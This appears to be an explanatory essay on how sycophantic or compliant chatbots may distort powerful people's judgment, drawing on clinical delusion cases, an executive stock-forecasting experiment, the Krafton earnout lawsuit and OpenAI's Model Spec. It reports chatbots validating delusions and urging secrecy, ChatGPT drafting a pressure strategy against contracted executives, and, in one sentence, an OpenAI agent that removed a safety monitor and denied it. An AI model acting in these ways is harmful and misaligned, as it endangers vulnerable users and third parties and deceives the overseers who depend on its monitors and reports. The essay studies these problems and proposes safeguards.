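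### Would the delusion have appeared anyway?

One of the first detailed clinical cases shows how hard this question is to answer. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but not of psychosis. She was taking an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

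The chatbot first told her it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept pressing it through another sleepless night. It listed traces he had left online, told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with medication, and she went home after seven days.

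Three months later, the delusions came back. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic drug and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept badly because of air travel. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. This suggests that sleep loss and medication changes could make her psychotic without much reinforcement from an agreeable chatbot. GPT-4o could still have contributed to the first episode, since that episode may have made her more vulnerable to a second.

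Ms. A had worked with language models and understood how they function, but that knowledge didn't protect her. Having funded an AI laboratory may not protect a chief executive either.

In other cases, drug use makes the chatbot's role harder to judge. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected his behavior and his engagement with treatment, not as the primary cause of his psychosis. The chatbot at most amplified his condition, but a chatbot that does this can still cause harm if it persuades a patient not to follow medical advice.

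Danish psychiatrists have described a case that is harder to attribute to earlier illness. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt ChatGPT knew him. Over the following weeks, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies consistently reinforced the belief and urged him to keep it from people who wouldn't understand. He compared himself to Winston Churchill and contacted several prominent politicians before his family took him to hospital. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

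His psychiatrists conclude that chatbots can lead to severe delusions in people without an obvious predisposition. The transcript supports a large role for ChatGPT in what he believed, and the diary is an extreme example of personalization. The transcript is weaker evidence that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. He was finishing a thesis while both parents were seriously ill and another close relative was dying. His final diagnosis was a manic episode, and people often have their first one in their twenties. When he arrived at hospital, he mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but the staff didn't ask further. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions and contacted its author, so the article may have influenced his later account.

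Lost sleep is especially difficult to interpret because it can be either a symptom or a cause of mania. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, including to a chatbot at night. But a fascinating conversation can also keep someone awake, and the lost sleep can trigger mania. An AI could therefore contribute to an episode just by keeping someone up talking, even if it never flattered them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* treats disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people as harms that may come before an obvious crisis.

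The existing evidence shows more clearly that chatbots amplify delusions than that they cause them. Transcripts record chatbots agreeing with delusions and adding details, but establishing causation requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, says the evidence can't establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse. Morrin and colleagues conclude that the evidence currently favors the view that chatbots reinforce delusions, rather than bring on schizophrenia in people who didn't have it.

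Researchers could learn more by following a large group of new users, recording their sleep, drug use and psychiatric history at the start, and comparing those who got a more agreeable model with those who got a less agreeable one. Assigning anyone to a model that endorses delusions would be unethical. But companies sometimes change their models for some users before others, and researchers might be able to use anonymized health records to check whether psychiatric admissions changed as well.

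### How could a conversation amplify a belief?

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which the user and the chatbot influence each other. Folie à deux is a condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

In their account, a user voices a suspicion. The chatbot treats it as reasonable, because it was trained in a way that taught it to validate people and because it adapts its replies to what the user has written. The reply is fluent and confident and seems to come from an outsider, so the user becomes surer. The user's next message is more suspicious, and the chatbot adapts to that too. Meanwhile, the user may grow attached to the chatbot and spend less time with people who would disagree.

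They tested part of this in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with different levels of paranoia, and a second copy played the chatbot, with one of six personas ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that such a model can adapt to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. As the researchers acknowledge, it shows little about people, because the simulated user may be more suggestible than a person.

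For someone with power, other people's reactions could also become part of the loop. Suppose the pump maker's chief executive tells her AI that two directors had lunch without her, and it agrees that this is worrying. She is cold to them at the next board meeting. They meet again, this time to discuss her behavior, and she hears about it. Now she has real evidence to give the AI, although her own suspicion produced it. An ordinary user's suspicions can also alienate people, but those people are less likely to meet about whether to replace the user.

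Believing that an AI is highly intelligent may be more dangerous than seeing it as a friend. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs about general knowledge changed more when they thought a chatbot was intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious was less predictive. Pierre and colleagues similarly suspect that treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence is a risk factor. A leader who dismisses the idea of falling in love with an AI might still consider it the cleverest adviser she has ever had.

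### How does grandiose delusion differ from hubris?

A grandiose delusion concerns a person's own supposed powers, identity or mission. It can look a lot like the syndrome that Owen and Davidson described:

| Feature | Grandiose delusion | Hubris syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Main belief | Special powers or a mission with little or no basis in fact | An inflated view of power or success that is real |
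| Contrary evidence | Leaves the belief intact | The leader plays it down and shows contempt for critics |
| Need for power | None | Substantial power must come first |
| Speed | From a sleepless night to a few months in the cases above | Usually years in office |
| Other people | Family and friends often see that something is wrong | Subordinates and supporters may share or reward the confidence |
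| Other signs | Sometimes sleeplessness, racing thoughts or hallucinations | Restlessness, impulsiveness and neglect of detail |
| Course | Can clear with treatment and can return | Owen says it fades after the leader loses power, but Selten has doubts |

The two conditions overlap enough that someone using a checklist could confuse them. A man who thinks God has chosen him to save Europe, and is certain that God will vindicate him, shows messianic zeal, excessive self-confidence and one of the five features supposedly unique to hubris syndrome. He would meet Owen and Davidson's threshold, except that they require the person to hold power and Owen excludes people with a mental illness. If he were a head of government, only the exclusion for mental illness would distinguish the two conditions, and it depends on somebody noticing the illness.

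What the leader believes is a better guide to whether she is deluded than how confident she is. If the pump maker's chief executive thinks only she can run the company, she may be arrogant, but her board could debate the point with her. The board would have nothing to debate if she thought the company's pumps carried coded instructions meant for her. Beliefs such as "I have discovered a technology that will make every competitor obsolete" fall in between. Most people who say this are wrong, but a few founders have been nearly right, and an AI that knows only what a founder has told it can't easily tell whether she is one of them.

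Ms. A recovered within a week, which is very different from a slow change of character in office. The cases most resemble the concern about leaders in their conversations, where chatbots told people that their ideas were historic and explained away objections. A chatbot could treat a leader the same way for years without the leader becoming delusional.

### What carries over to powerful people?

The studies can't show whether powerful people are more likely to develop these delusions. The Stanford log study has demographic information for only four of its 19 participants, and the Danish records describe people who were already psychiatric patients.

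Leaders have some protection from these delusions. They usually have to be well enough to do a demanding job, and a minister with ten meetings a day has less time to spend 300 hours with a chatbot. More people would also notice if she started talking about a secret mission.

But they may not act on what they notice. The Danish student's family took him to hospital, whereas a chief executive's assistant might only rearrange the executive's diary. Leaders also lose sleep, cross time zones and work under severe stress, all of which featured in the clinical cases. Leaders can also do more before anyone stops them. The student wrote to politicians, who could ignore him, but a politician with the same belief about tariffs might be able to change tariff policy.

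If OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent applied to a hypothetical group of 10,000 chief executives, ministers and generals, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some of the seven would be flagged wrongly, and others would be ill for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, such an illness in one general with authority over weapons could matter more than in thousands of other users.

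In *Manipulating minds*, Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer of RAND, an American research organization that often advises the military, ask whether AI-induced psychosis could threaten national security, including through deliberate use by an adversary. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that they found 49 documented cases. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports that most of these involved people with earlier mental health conditions, and that the evidence is too limited to establish scale or causation. The RAND researchers think the effects will probably be limited in the near term and are unlikely to reach people in key security posts. They are more concerned about someone deliberately targeting such people, or about more advanced AI systems influencing them.

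That is a reasonable reading of the cases so far, but it concerns psychosis, and people in sensitive posts could make serious mistakes without being close to psychotic. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that milder effects are more common than outright delusion. People become somewhat surer of an idea, or find it more important than before, and the change can last. Such changes wouldn't put a leader in hospital or cause her to fail a security screening, so researchers would have to look for them in her decisions.

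## What happens when executives and officials decide with AI?

Few decisions by leaders leave a public record of what a chatbot contributed, and even basic figures on how often leaders consult AI are scarce. *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, cites an IBM study in which 61 percent of chief executives were adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. But that figure describes what their companies are doing, and a chief executive can approve an AI agent for the complaints department without ever asking a chatbot for advice.

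Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he used AI every day and that it helped him write, think and come up with ideas. Nvidia sells chips that run AI, so he has a commercial reason to praise it. I by IMD also quotes Amar Bhidé, a professor at Columbia University, who says that chief executives fib. Executives may exaggerate their use of AI to look modern, and politicians may keep quiet about theirs to avoid ridicule.

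In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French competitor. He said he used them mainly for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. If Kristersson does ask for the opposite view, he is using AI in the way recommended under the rival hypothesis. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, questions also drew far less sycophancy than assertions did. But people tend to tell newspapers about their more sensible habits, so his account may be incomplete.

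Two months later, Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become close. He said he was using it to help build models for decisions affecting him, his organization and its readiness, because he wanted to make better decisions at the right time. He was talking about leadership and readiness, not about choosing targets.

These statements show that a head of government and a general had begun to treat chatbots as advisers and considered this ordinary enough to mention in public. Neither statement shows whether the AI agreed with its user or changed a decision.

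Neither man said he now consulted other people less, which would matter more than how many questions he asked a chatbot. In a University of Bath announcement, Professor Lindebaum warns that managers who use AI as a shortcut may stop asking important questions and seeking different perspectives. He and his colleagues think this is most likely under intense time pressure, which ministers and generals often face. Testing the prediction would require records of whom leaders consulted before and after they started using AI.

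### Forecasting the price of Nvidia

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe the closest thing to an experiment on leaders, in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, Huang's company. Çelebi (2025) explains in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that everyone first saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT on their own. Afterwards, everyone could revise their forecast.

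| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

The two groups had started with similar expectations, so the different conversations left their one-month forecasts about $7.31 apart. For a $130 share, that would be a gap of 5 to 6 percent.

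These participants resemble the leaders in the hypothesis more than the online volunteers in most experiments do, and the researchers measured accuracy. The result appears to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate, but the executives all forecast the same share over one month, so their accuracy depended heavily on how its price moved. Suppose an executive raises her forecast from $140 to $145 after talking to ChatGPT. Her error grows from $10 to $15 if the price ends at $130, but shrinks from $10 to $5 if it ends at $150. With hundreds of participants, the study can show fairly reliably that ChatGPT made forecasts more optimistic. Showing that this optimism is usually a mistake would require forecasts of many shares, including some that had been falling.

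The measure of overconfidence is also indirect. The researchers counted forecasts with decimals, such as $137.20 rather than $137, as a sign that people were too sure of themselves. Decimals are related to overprecision, but a chatbot that adds 3 percent to a price of $133.20 will produce one, and an executive who copies the answer may be no surer than before. A group that settles on a compromise will probably pick a round number, however confident its members are. The researchers could have measured overconfidence better by asking each person for a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the future price, then checking how often it did.

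Nor did the experiment test sycophancy. If ChatGPT had flattered people, it would have made optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic. The average could still have risen. Imagine that 80 of 100 executives expect the price to rise and 20 expect it to fall, and that ChatGPT pushes each of them $5 further in the direction they already favored. The average forecast goes up by $3:

(80 × $5 − 20 × $5) ÷ 100 = $3

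An increase in the average could therefore reflect either flattery or general optimism about Nvidia. Comparing people who first expected a rise with those who first expected a fall would help separate the two.

A strong possible explanation is that ChatGPT is generally optimistic, and might have given a pessimist the same cheerful forecast it gave an optimist. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models' forecasts extend recent trends in share prices too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. In a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Green said that models make these errors even though they demonstrably contain knowledge of them, and that rewording the request helped only modestly.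 Nvidia's price had climbed steeply, and ChatGPT may have extended that trend, since the version the executives used had no live market data.

This matters for the hypothesis because an AI can make a leader overconfident without agreeing with her. The pump maker's chief executive might think the software firm was overpriced until an AI persuaded her to buy it by projecting that last year's growth would continue. She would then lose as much money as if the AI had flattered her, and making it less sycophantic wouldn't prevent the loss.

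Çelebi summarizes several other explanations from Parra-Moyano and colleagues. Many executives were impressed by ChatGPT's detailed and confident replies and gave them more weight than their own judgment. A soaring price might also make a human uneasy, a reaction ChatGPT doesn't have. People in the discussion groups heard a range of views and may have moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive. These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

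In the experiments on power, people who felt powerful gave less weight to advice. If the executives really did trust ChatGPT more than themselves, that complicates the argument from those experiments. Perhaps leaders resist advice from people but not from machines, or perhaps these executives knew little about share prices and were right to look for help.

The study also had no group that reconsidered alone, without ChatGPT or colleagues. The decline in ChatGPT users' accuracy is some evidence, but part of it could have come from looking at the chart a second time. The advantage of human discussion may also be smaller in a real company. Participants talked with peers and had little to fear from disagreeing, whereas a chief executive's staff may be less frank. If they have stopped objecting, she loses less by asking ChatGPT instead.

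### The chief executive who didn't want to pay

The best-documented case of a leader planning with a chatbot comes from a lawsuit over a video game. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Lori Will, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, used internal messages and testimony to reconstruct how a chief executive consulted ChatGPT in a dispute worth up to $250 million.

Krafton, a South Korean game company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised the sellers up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if the studio brought in enough revenue:

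earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

The earnout would reach its limit at about $150 million in revenue. Until then, every additional $30 of revenue added about $94 to what Krafton owed.

The contract also let the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, keep running it and decide when to release games, as long as at least one of the three still worked there. Krafton could fire them only for cause, which the contract defined narrowly as fraud, intentional dishonesty and other serious misconduct.

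By May 2025, the studio was preparing to release an early version of its game Subnautica 2 in August. Krafton's finance team predicted that a successful release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million in its main scenario and $242.2 million in its best one. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the acquisition and felt Krafton had overpaid. He feared that paying the earnout would give him a reputation as a "pushover". In one message he said the issue wasn't money and that "it just feels awful to be taken advantage of". His complaint had some basis. Cleveland had burned out after an earlier game failed and was working about four hours a week, mainly on a possible film, and McGuire had also stepped back from making games. But Krafton had known about and accepted these changes, and Gill was still running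 the studio full-time.

Kim did get honest advice from Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development. She told him that the game wasn't in such bad shape, which could be a problem in a lawsuit. On June 2 she warned him that firing the three executives for cause would probably not remove the earnout and could expose Krafton to a lawsuit and damage its reputation.

Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park that the contract meant Krafton could "only be dragged around", and that the studio could choose its release date without Krafton. Park sent him the clause that gave the three executives control while any of them remained. The clause suggested that Krafton could gain control of the release date by removing all three. A late release could then keep revenue down during the period that counted toward the earnout.

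At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He then asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. It wrote a strategy that included a "pressure and leverage package" and a set of steps for different scenarios, and Kim shared this with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will concluded that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month and gave three examples:

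| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Told fans online that it had asked the founders to lead the game again, and falsely said they were considering it |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Locked the studio out of Steam, the largest store for its PC games, so it couldn't release Subnautica 2 |
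| Prepare material for a legal defense | Sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their old roles, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work |

The strategy also recommended incentives to keep key staff, and a mix of hard and soft tactics to get moderates at the studio to push for a compromise.

Losing access to Steam forced Gill to negotiate, but the talks stalled. On June 27 Yoon told Kim that it might be easier to "just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1 Krafton sent all three executives termination letters whose only stated reason was that they intended to release the game too early.

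### The ruling and the settlement

After the sellers' representative sued, Krafton dropped its argument about an early release. It claimed instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data. In March 2026, Will rejected these reasons as pretexts. Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles, and the executives had copied the files to protect the studio's work and later returned them.

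The judge reinstated Gill as chief executive, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and barred it from using the studio's board to obstruct the release. She extended the main earnout deadline by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and the ruling, to September 15, 2026. She didn't reinstate the founders, because the contract let the studio keep its independence as long as one of the three remained. She left damages to a second phase of the case.

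The dispute continued for several months. Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026) describes a filing made four days after the ruling that accused Krafton of leaking a release date to constrain Gill. According to Windows Central, Gill's lawyers were objecting to an internal memo in which the outgoing chief executive, a Krafton appointee, wrote that the game was ready for an early release in May.

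The two sides settled before the court decided on damages, as The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses after CEO who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Gill left again as part of the deal. He said Krafton would pay the developers significantly more than the original contract required and would include everyone at the studio, even recent hires. Krafton will make the payments yearly over three years.

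Subnautica 2 came out in May 2026 and sold more than four million copies by July 1. The Next Web considers this effective proof that Krafton had tried to sabotage a hit to avoid paying the people who made it. The sales show that players wanted the game, but not whether it was ready in August 2025, because the version they bought had about nine more months of work. The court didn't need to settle whether it was ready then, because the contract let the studio's executives choose the release date.

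### Did ChatGPT flatter Kim, or just do what he asked?

On the question Kim cared about most, ChatGPT told him that he was wrong about the contract and could not get out of it, in effect agreeing with Park. Telling him he was right would have been sycophantic. Nothing that Will quotes from ChatGPT praises him or his judgment.

But the record is incomplete, because Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the earnout. ChatGPT's answer in that conversation is known only from his message to Park, which began, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult". The words "now" and "starts" could mean that earlier replies had been more encouraging, or Kim may just have phrased it loosely. If ChatGPT had told him for several days that he was the victim of an unfair deal, the case would look much more like sycophancy.

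The remaining evidence fits compliance better. Kim first asked whether Krafton could escape the earnout, which is partly a factual question, and ChatGPT gave him an unwelcome answer. He then asked what Krafton should do if the sellers refused a deal. This time he took the aim for granted, and ChatGPT gave him a plan to achieve it. It didn't have to withdraw its warning, because Kim had stopped asking about the risk. If he had instead asked how to pay the earnout and explain it to his shareholders, ChatGPT would probably have written that plan just as readily.

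Compliance and sycophancy can overlap. Ye and colleagues point out that a reply can be sycophantic because of what it omits, and a plan that never mentions the chance of breaking a contract might qualify. The part of ChatGPT's strategy that the judge quotes doesn't mention it, but she quotes only a summary. That summary also includes advice to seek outside consultation and leave room for negotiation. A tough consultant might have given Krafton much the same plan. Unlike ChatGPT, the consultant could also have called Park, asked what the lawyers thought, or refused to continue.

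Someone could test this fairly easily by giving several AI models the same contract and the same sequence of questions, with the user saying he felt cheated in one version and staying neutral in the other. If a model rated the chances of cancelling the earnout higher when the user said he felt cheated, that would be sycophancy. If its legal assessment stayed the same but it wrote an aggressive plan whenever a user asked for one, that would be compliance. The two problems would need different remedies, because a model trained never to flatter could still write the plan.

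How much ChatGPT changed what Krafton did is also unclear. Kim had a large financial incentive and wounded pride before he consulted it. In May, a Krafton employee had told a colleague that people seemed to be inventing excuses not to pay the earnout. Yoon circulated his own list of next steps on June 4, and he was the one who suggested going ahead with the takeover. Kim had also brought in Krafton's legal department by the end of May, so ChatGPT didn't simply replace his lawyers. Its clearest contributions were the idea of the task force and a ready-made set of tactics. It may have made Kim's aim easier to pursue without making him more convinced of it.

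That could be dangerous in itself. A chief executive who wants to do something unwise normally has to find people to plan it, and some of them may delay or ask awkward questions. If an AI writes the first draft, she can give her staff a detailed strategy and ask them only to carry it out. Krafton's employees may have found a plan with headings and scenarios harder to question than a boss's vague wish to avoid paying, although the ruling does not show that they did.

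Losing in court doesn't prove that Kim's judgment was poor. Suppose that paying the earnout would have cost $192 million, and that fighting and losing would have cost the same amount plus $20 million in legal fees and other damage. If fighting had a 30 percent chance of avoiding the whole payment, its expected cost would have been about $148 million:

0.7 × $212 million ≈ $148 million

On these invented numbers, fighting would have been cheaper on average if it had a better than 9 percent chance of success. Breaking a promise can still be wrong even when it is profitable on average. To show that Kim was overconfident, one would need to compare the chance of success he had in mind with a realistic estimate. The messages show that he was angry and worried about looking weak, but not that he was too sure of winning.

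The case is even weaker evidence of hubris syndrome. Kim disregarded a warning, but he kept talking to the colleague who gave it. His fear of looking like a pushover suggests insecurity at least as much as grandiosity. Messages from a few weeks of the dispute can't show whether his character had changed since he gained power.

The ruling against Krafton rested on the contract and on the lack of a valid reason for the firings, so Krafton would still have broken the contract if a human consultant had written the same plan. The AI conversations helped to show what Krafton was trying to do, but they were less central to its defeat than *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, suggests. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' prompts may not be privileged, so a court could require a company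 to hand them over as evidence.

Kim's conversations became public through the same legal process. If a chatbot persuades a chief executive to honor an expensive contract, nobody sues and no judge publishes the messages. The Krafton case shows that a powerful person can use an AI to pursue a plan after both a colleague and the AI told him about a serious obstacle. It can't show how often this happens, or how often AI talks leaders out of a bad idea.

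### "AI psychosis" in the boardroom

Leaders can make a different kind of misjudgment when they decide about AI itself. In May 2026 Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management software company Box, wrote that chief executives were "uniquely prone to AI psychosis". He did not mean clinical delusions. Angelo (2026) reports that Levie thought chief executives were prone to it because they are too far from the work that remains after an AI produces its first result.

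He calls that first result the "happy path". it-daily gives the example of a chief executive who has an AI build a prototype or generate a contract, sees that it looks good, and concludes that AI agents could take over the whole task. She doesn't see the employee who has to review the code, fix the bugs and find calls to software libraries that don't exist, or the lawyer who removes risky clauses from the contract and makes it fit the company's existing agreements.

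A little arithmetic shows how a good demonstration can mislead. Levie mentions 10 or 20 further steps. Suppose there are 20, and an AI completes each one correctly 95 percent of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody catches them, it will get through all 20 without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A chief executive who watched the AI do only one step would see it succeed almost every time, while an employee who needed all 20 steps done correctly would usually find a failure somewhere. Both impressions would be accurate. If reliability rose to 99 percent per step, the AI would complete all 20 steps about 82 percent of the time. The chief executive might barely notice that improvement, but it could make her impression much more realistic for the whole task.

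The pump maker's chief executive could make this kind of error even if the AI isn't sycophantic. After watching it draft a good supply contract, she might assume that drafting is all her lawyers do and cut her legal department in half, without knowing that they spend most of their time reconciling new contracts with the warranties in old ones.

Agreement from the AI could make the mistake worse. If she asked the same AI whether it could replace half of her lawyers, an agreeable answer would confirm what the demonstration had led her to believe, while an accurate one might include a question about what the lawyers do all day. Levie's remark is poor evidence for the hypothesis about agreeable AI because it doesn't depend on either answer.

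Levie offers no measurements to support his argument, and it could be wrong in some companies. Chief executives who used to write code or draft contracts may remember the tedious parts well. Employees know more about the remaining work, but they have a reason to exaggerate its difficulty if they think AI might take their jobs. AI systems are improving quickly, so an executive who overestimates them one year may be about right the next. Researchers could test the claim by asking executives and their staff to predict how much human work a particular AI project will need, then recording how much it did need. If Levie is right, the executives' estimates should be too low, and lower than their staff's.

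He does identify a way that power can reduce correction without fear or contempt. The pump maker's lawyers might be willing to tell their boss about the old warranties, and she might be willing to listen. But the subject may never come up, because the lawyers assume she already knows and she doesn't know to ask.

### Which parts of the hypothesis do these cases bear on?

The first claim was that power reduces the correction a person receives and heeds. In the Krafton case, Kim received frank correction from a subordinate and from an AI but didn't act on either. Levie's remark concerns correction that never reaches a leader because she is too far from the work.

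These cases offer very little evidence on the second claim, that a personalized AI adds private and constant agreement. Kristersson, Taylor and Huang confirm that some powerful people consult AI often, but not that the AI agrees with them. The Nvidia experiment didn't vary how much the AI agreed with its users, and the AI's surviving answers to Kim include an important disagreement. None of the evidence shows what effect an AI's long memory of its user had.

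Of these sources, only the Nvidia experiment measured whether judgment got worse, which was the third claim. It suggests that consulting ChatGPT alone can be worse than talking to peers, but most likely because its answers were too optimistic about a rising stock. Kim's case looks more like an AI helping a leader carry out a decision than one distorting his beliefs.

The fourth claim was that the harm grows with the user's power. Kim's position let him turn a chatbot's suggestions into a lockout that affected a whole studio, and a court had to reverse it. An ordinary employee with the same grievance and plan could have done much less. This supports the idea that powerful users' mistakes have larger consequences. But none of these studies or cases compared powerful people with less powerful people using the same system, so none tested whether powerful people are also easier for an AI to mislead.

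## What could keep powerful users open to correction?

Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, heard about the obstacle to his plan from a colleague and from ChatGPT, and he went ahead anyway. An honest objection therefore helps only if the leader takes it seriously or someone else can stop them. Safeguards can change the AI, rely on the user's own habits, or give other people the authority to intervene.

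### Training and rules for the AI

Developers can make a model less agreeable by rewarding answers that correct a user's mistakes, even when the user would have preferred praise. Newer models' better results on SycoDrift suggest that this can work, although companies change many things between models, so something else may explain the improvement. Training can also make a model object too often. An AI that objects to 90 percent of both good and bad plans is as uninformative as one that approves 90 percent of both, and a busy chief executive would soon stop reading its objections. Answers about facts are also easier to score than answers about whether to trust a founder, so models may improve least on the questions leaders find hardest.

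In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to act as a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas and not to change position just to agree with someone. It also counted it as lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. An AI that praised the software firm's growth but knowingly kept quiet about the firm's departing customer would break that rule.

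The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. According to Newsroom America, models should still approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like the answer. Under these rules, the pump maker's chief executive should get a balanced assessment of the acquisition even if she sounds keen on it, unless she asks for a one-sided case. She may also be able to turn off the objections. Mowshowitz notes that users can still explicitly override any rule OpenAI places at the user level, which in the 2025 version included the rule against sycophancy.

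Faithfulness and honest disagreement can conflict when a user wants something unwise. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects both a model that seeks immediate approval and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. Its compromise is to warn users and then let them decide. One of its examples is an angry email the sender might regret. If ChatGPT had followed this rule with Kim, it might have written his takeover plan and repeated beside it that the contract stood in his way, but he could still have ignored the warning.

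OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this restraint by arguing that a company whose models obeyed only instructions it considered good for society would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The argument is especially strong for elected leaders, because an AI that overruled a minister would move some of her authority to the company that trained it. But a chief executive's mistakes may mostly harm her employees, whereas the sender of an angry email suffers much of the harm herself. OpenAI's fifth value, care, includes attention to the people a decision affects, so a model could reasonably mention the employees. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

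Models also have to follow the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully do so. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

The new version also covers memory, which often made models more agreeable in experiments. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German technology site, reports that a model shouldn't use personal context merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date or easy to misread, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. But an AI could accurately record that the pump maker's chief executive said in March that software customers rarely leave, and still let her statement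 distort the advice it gives her in June.

A company could set a stricter limit on what the AI remembers when its chief executive asks about a major decision. The AI could remember her preferred format and the company's products, but not her past opinions. This would also exclude some things she is right about. Storing the AI's corrections alongside her claims, which helped in one of the memory experiments, would keep more of that information.

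### Habits that depend on the user

TechTarget cites a Deloitte survey in which 60 percent of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions, and its author, Kompella, suggests several habits for them. One is to write down an initial view before consulting the AI. Suppose the pump maker's chief executive notes that she is 70 percent sure the software firm is worth $400 million. After an evening with her AI, she is 90 percent sure. Her odds have grown almost fourfold:

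(9 ÷ 1) ÷ (7 ÷ 3) ≈ 3.9

She can now ask which new fact justifies such a large change in her confidence. If the AI told her only that her reasoning was sound, she has no new fact to justify it. Without the note, she might remember having been nearly certain all along. The habit can backfire if she pastes the note into the conversation, because the AI can then see what to agree with.

Kompella also recommends neutral questions, which *Ask Don't Tell* supports. A leader might ask the AI to compare keeping, restructuring and selling a division instead of asking it to explain why selling is right. She can also describe the same facts in favorable, unfavorable and neutral terms and see whether the AI's conclusion changes. Neither technique can correct for one-sided documents. If the software firm's founder supplied all the documents and none mentions the departing customer, the AI could miss the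 problem however the question is worded.

Kompella advises getting the opposing case in a fresh session, with another model or another person writing the prompt, so that the assumptions of the first conversation don't carry over. A persuasive opposing case is weak evidence by itself, since an AI can write one against almost any plan. It is useful if it contains something the chief executive can check, such as how much revenue comes from two customers. Kompella does not test whether leaders who follow this routine make better decisions.

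All these habits require a leader to suspect that she might be wrong. In the experiments on power, people who had recalled having power were more confident but no more accurate. Users of sycophantic chatbots often considered them objective. A chief executive has little reason to open another session when a chatbot she considers objective has just confirmed her plan.

A survey of overall use could easily miss how rarely these safeguards are used by the people who most need them. Imagine 100 chief executives, 20 of whom are seriously overconfident. If 60 percent of the other 80 use the safeguards to check their AI's advice, and 10 percent of the overconfident ones do, then half of all the executives use them but 18 of the 20 overconfident ones do not.

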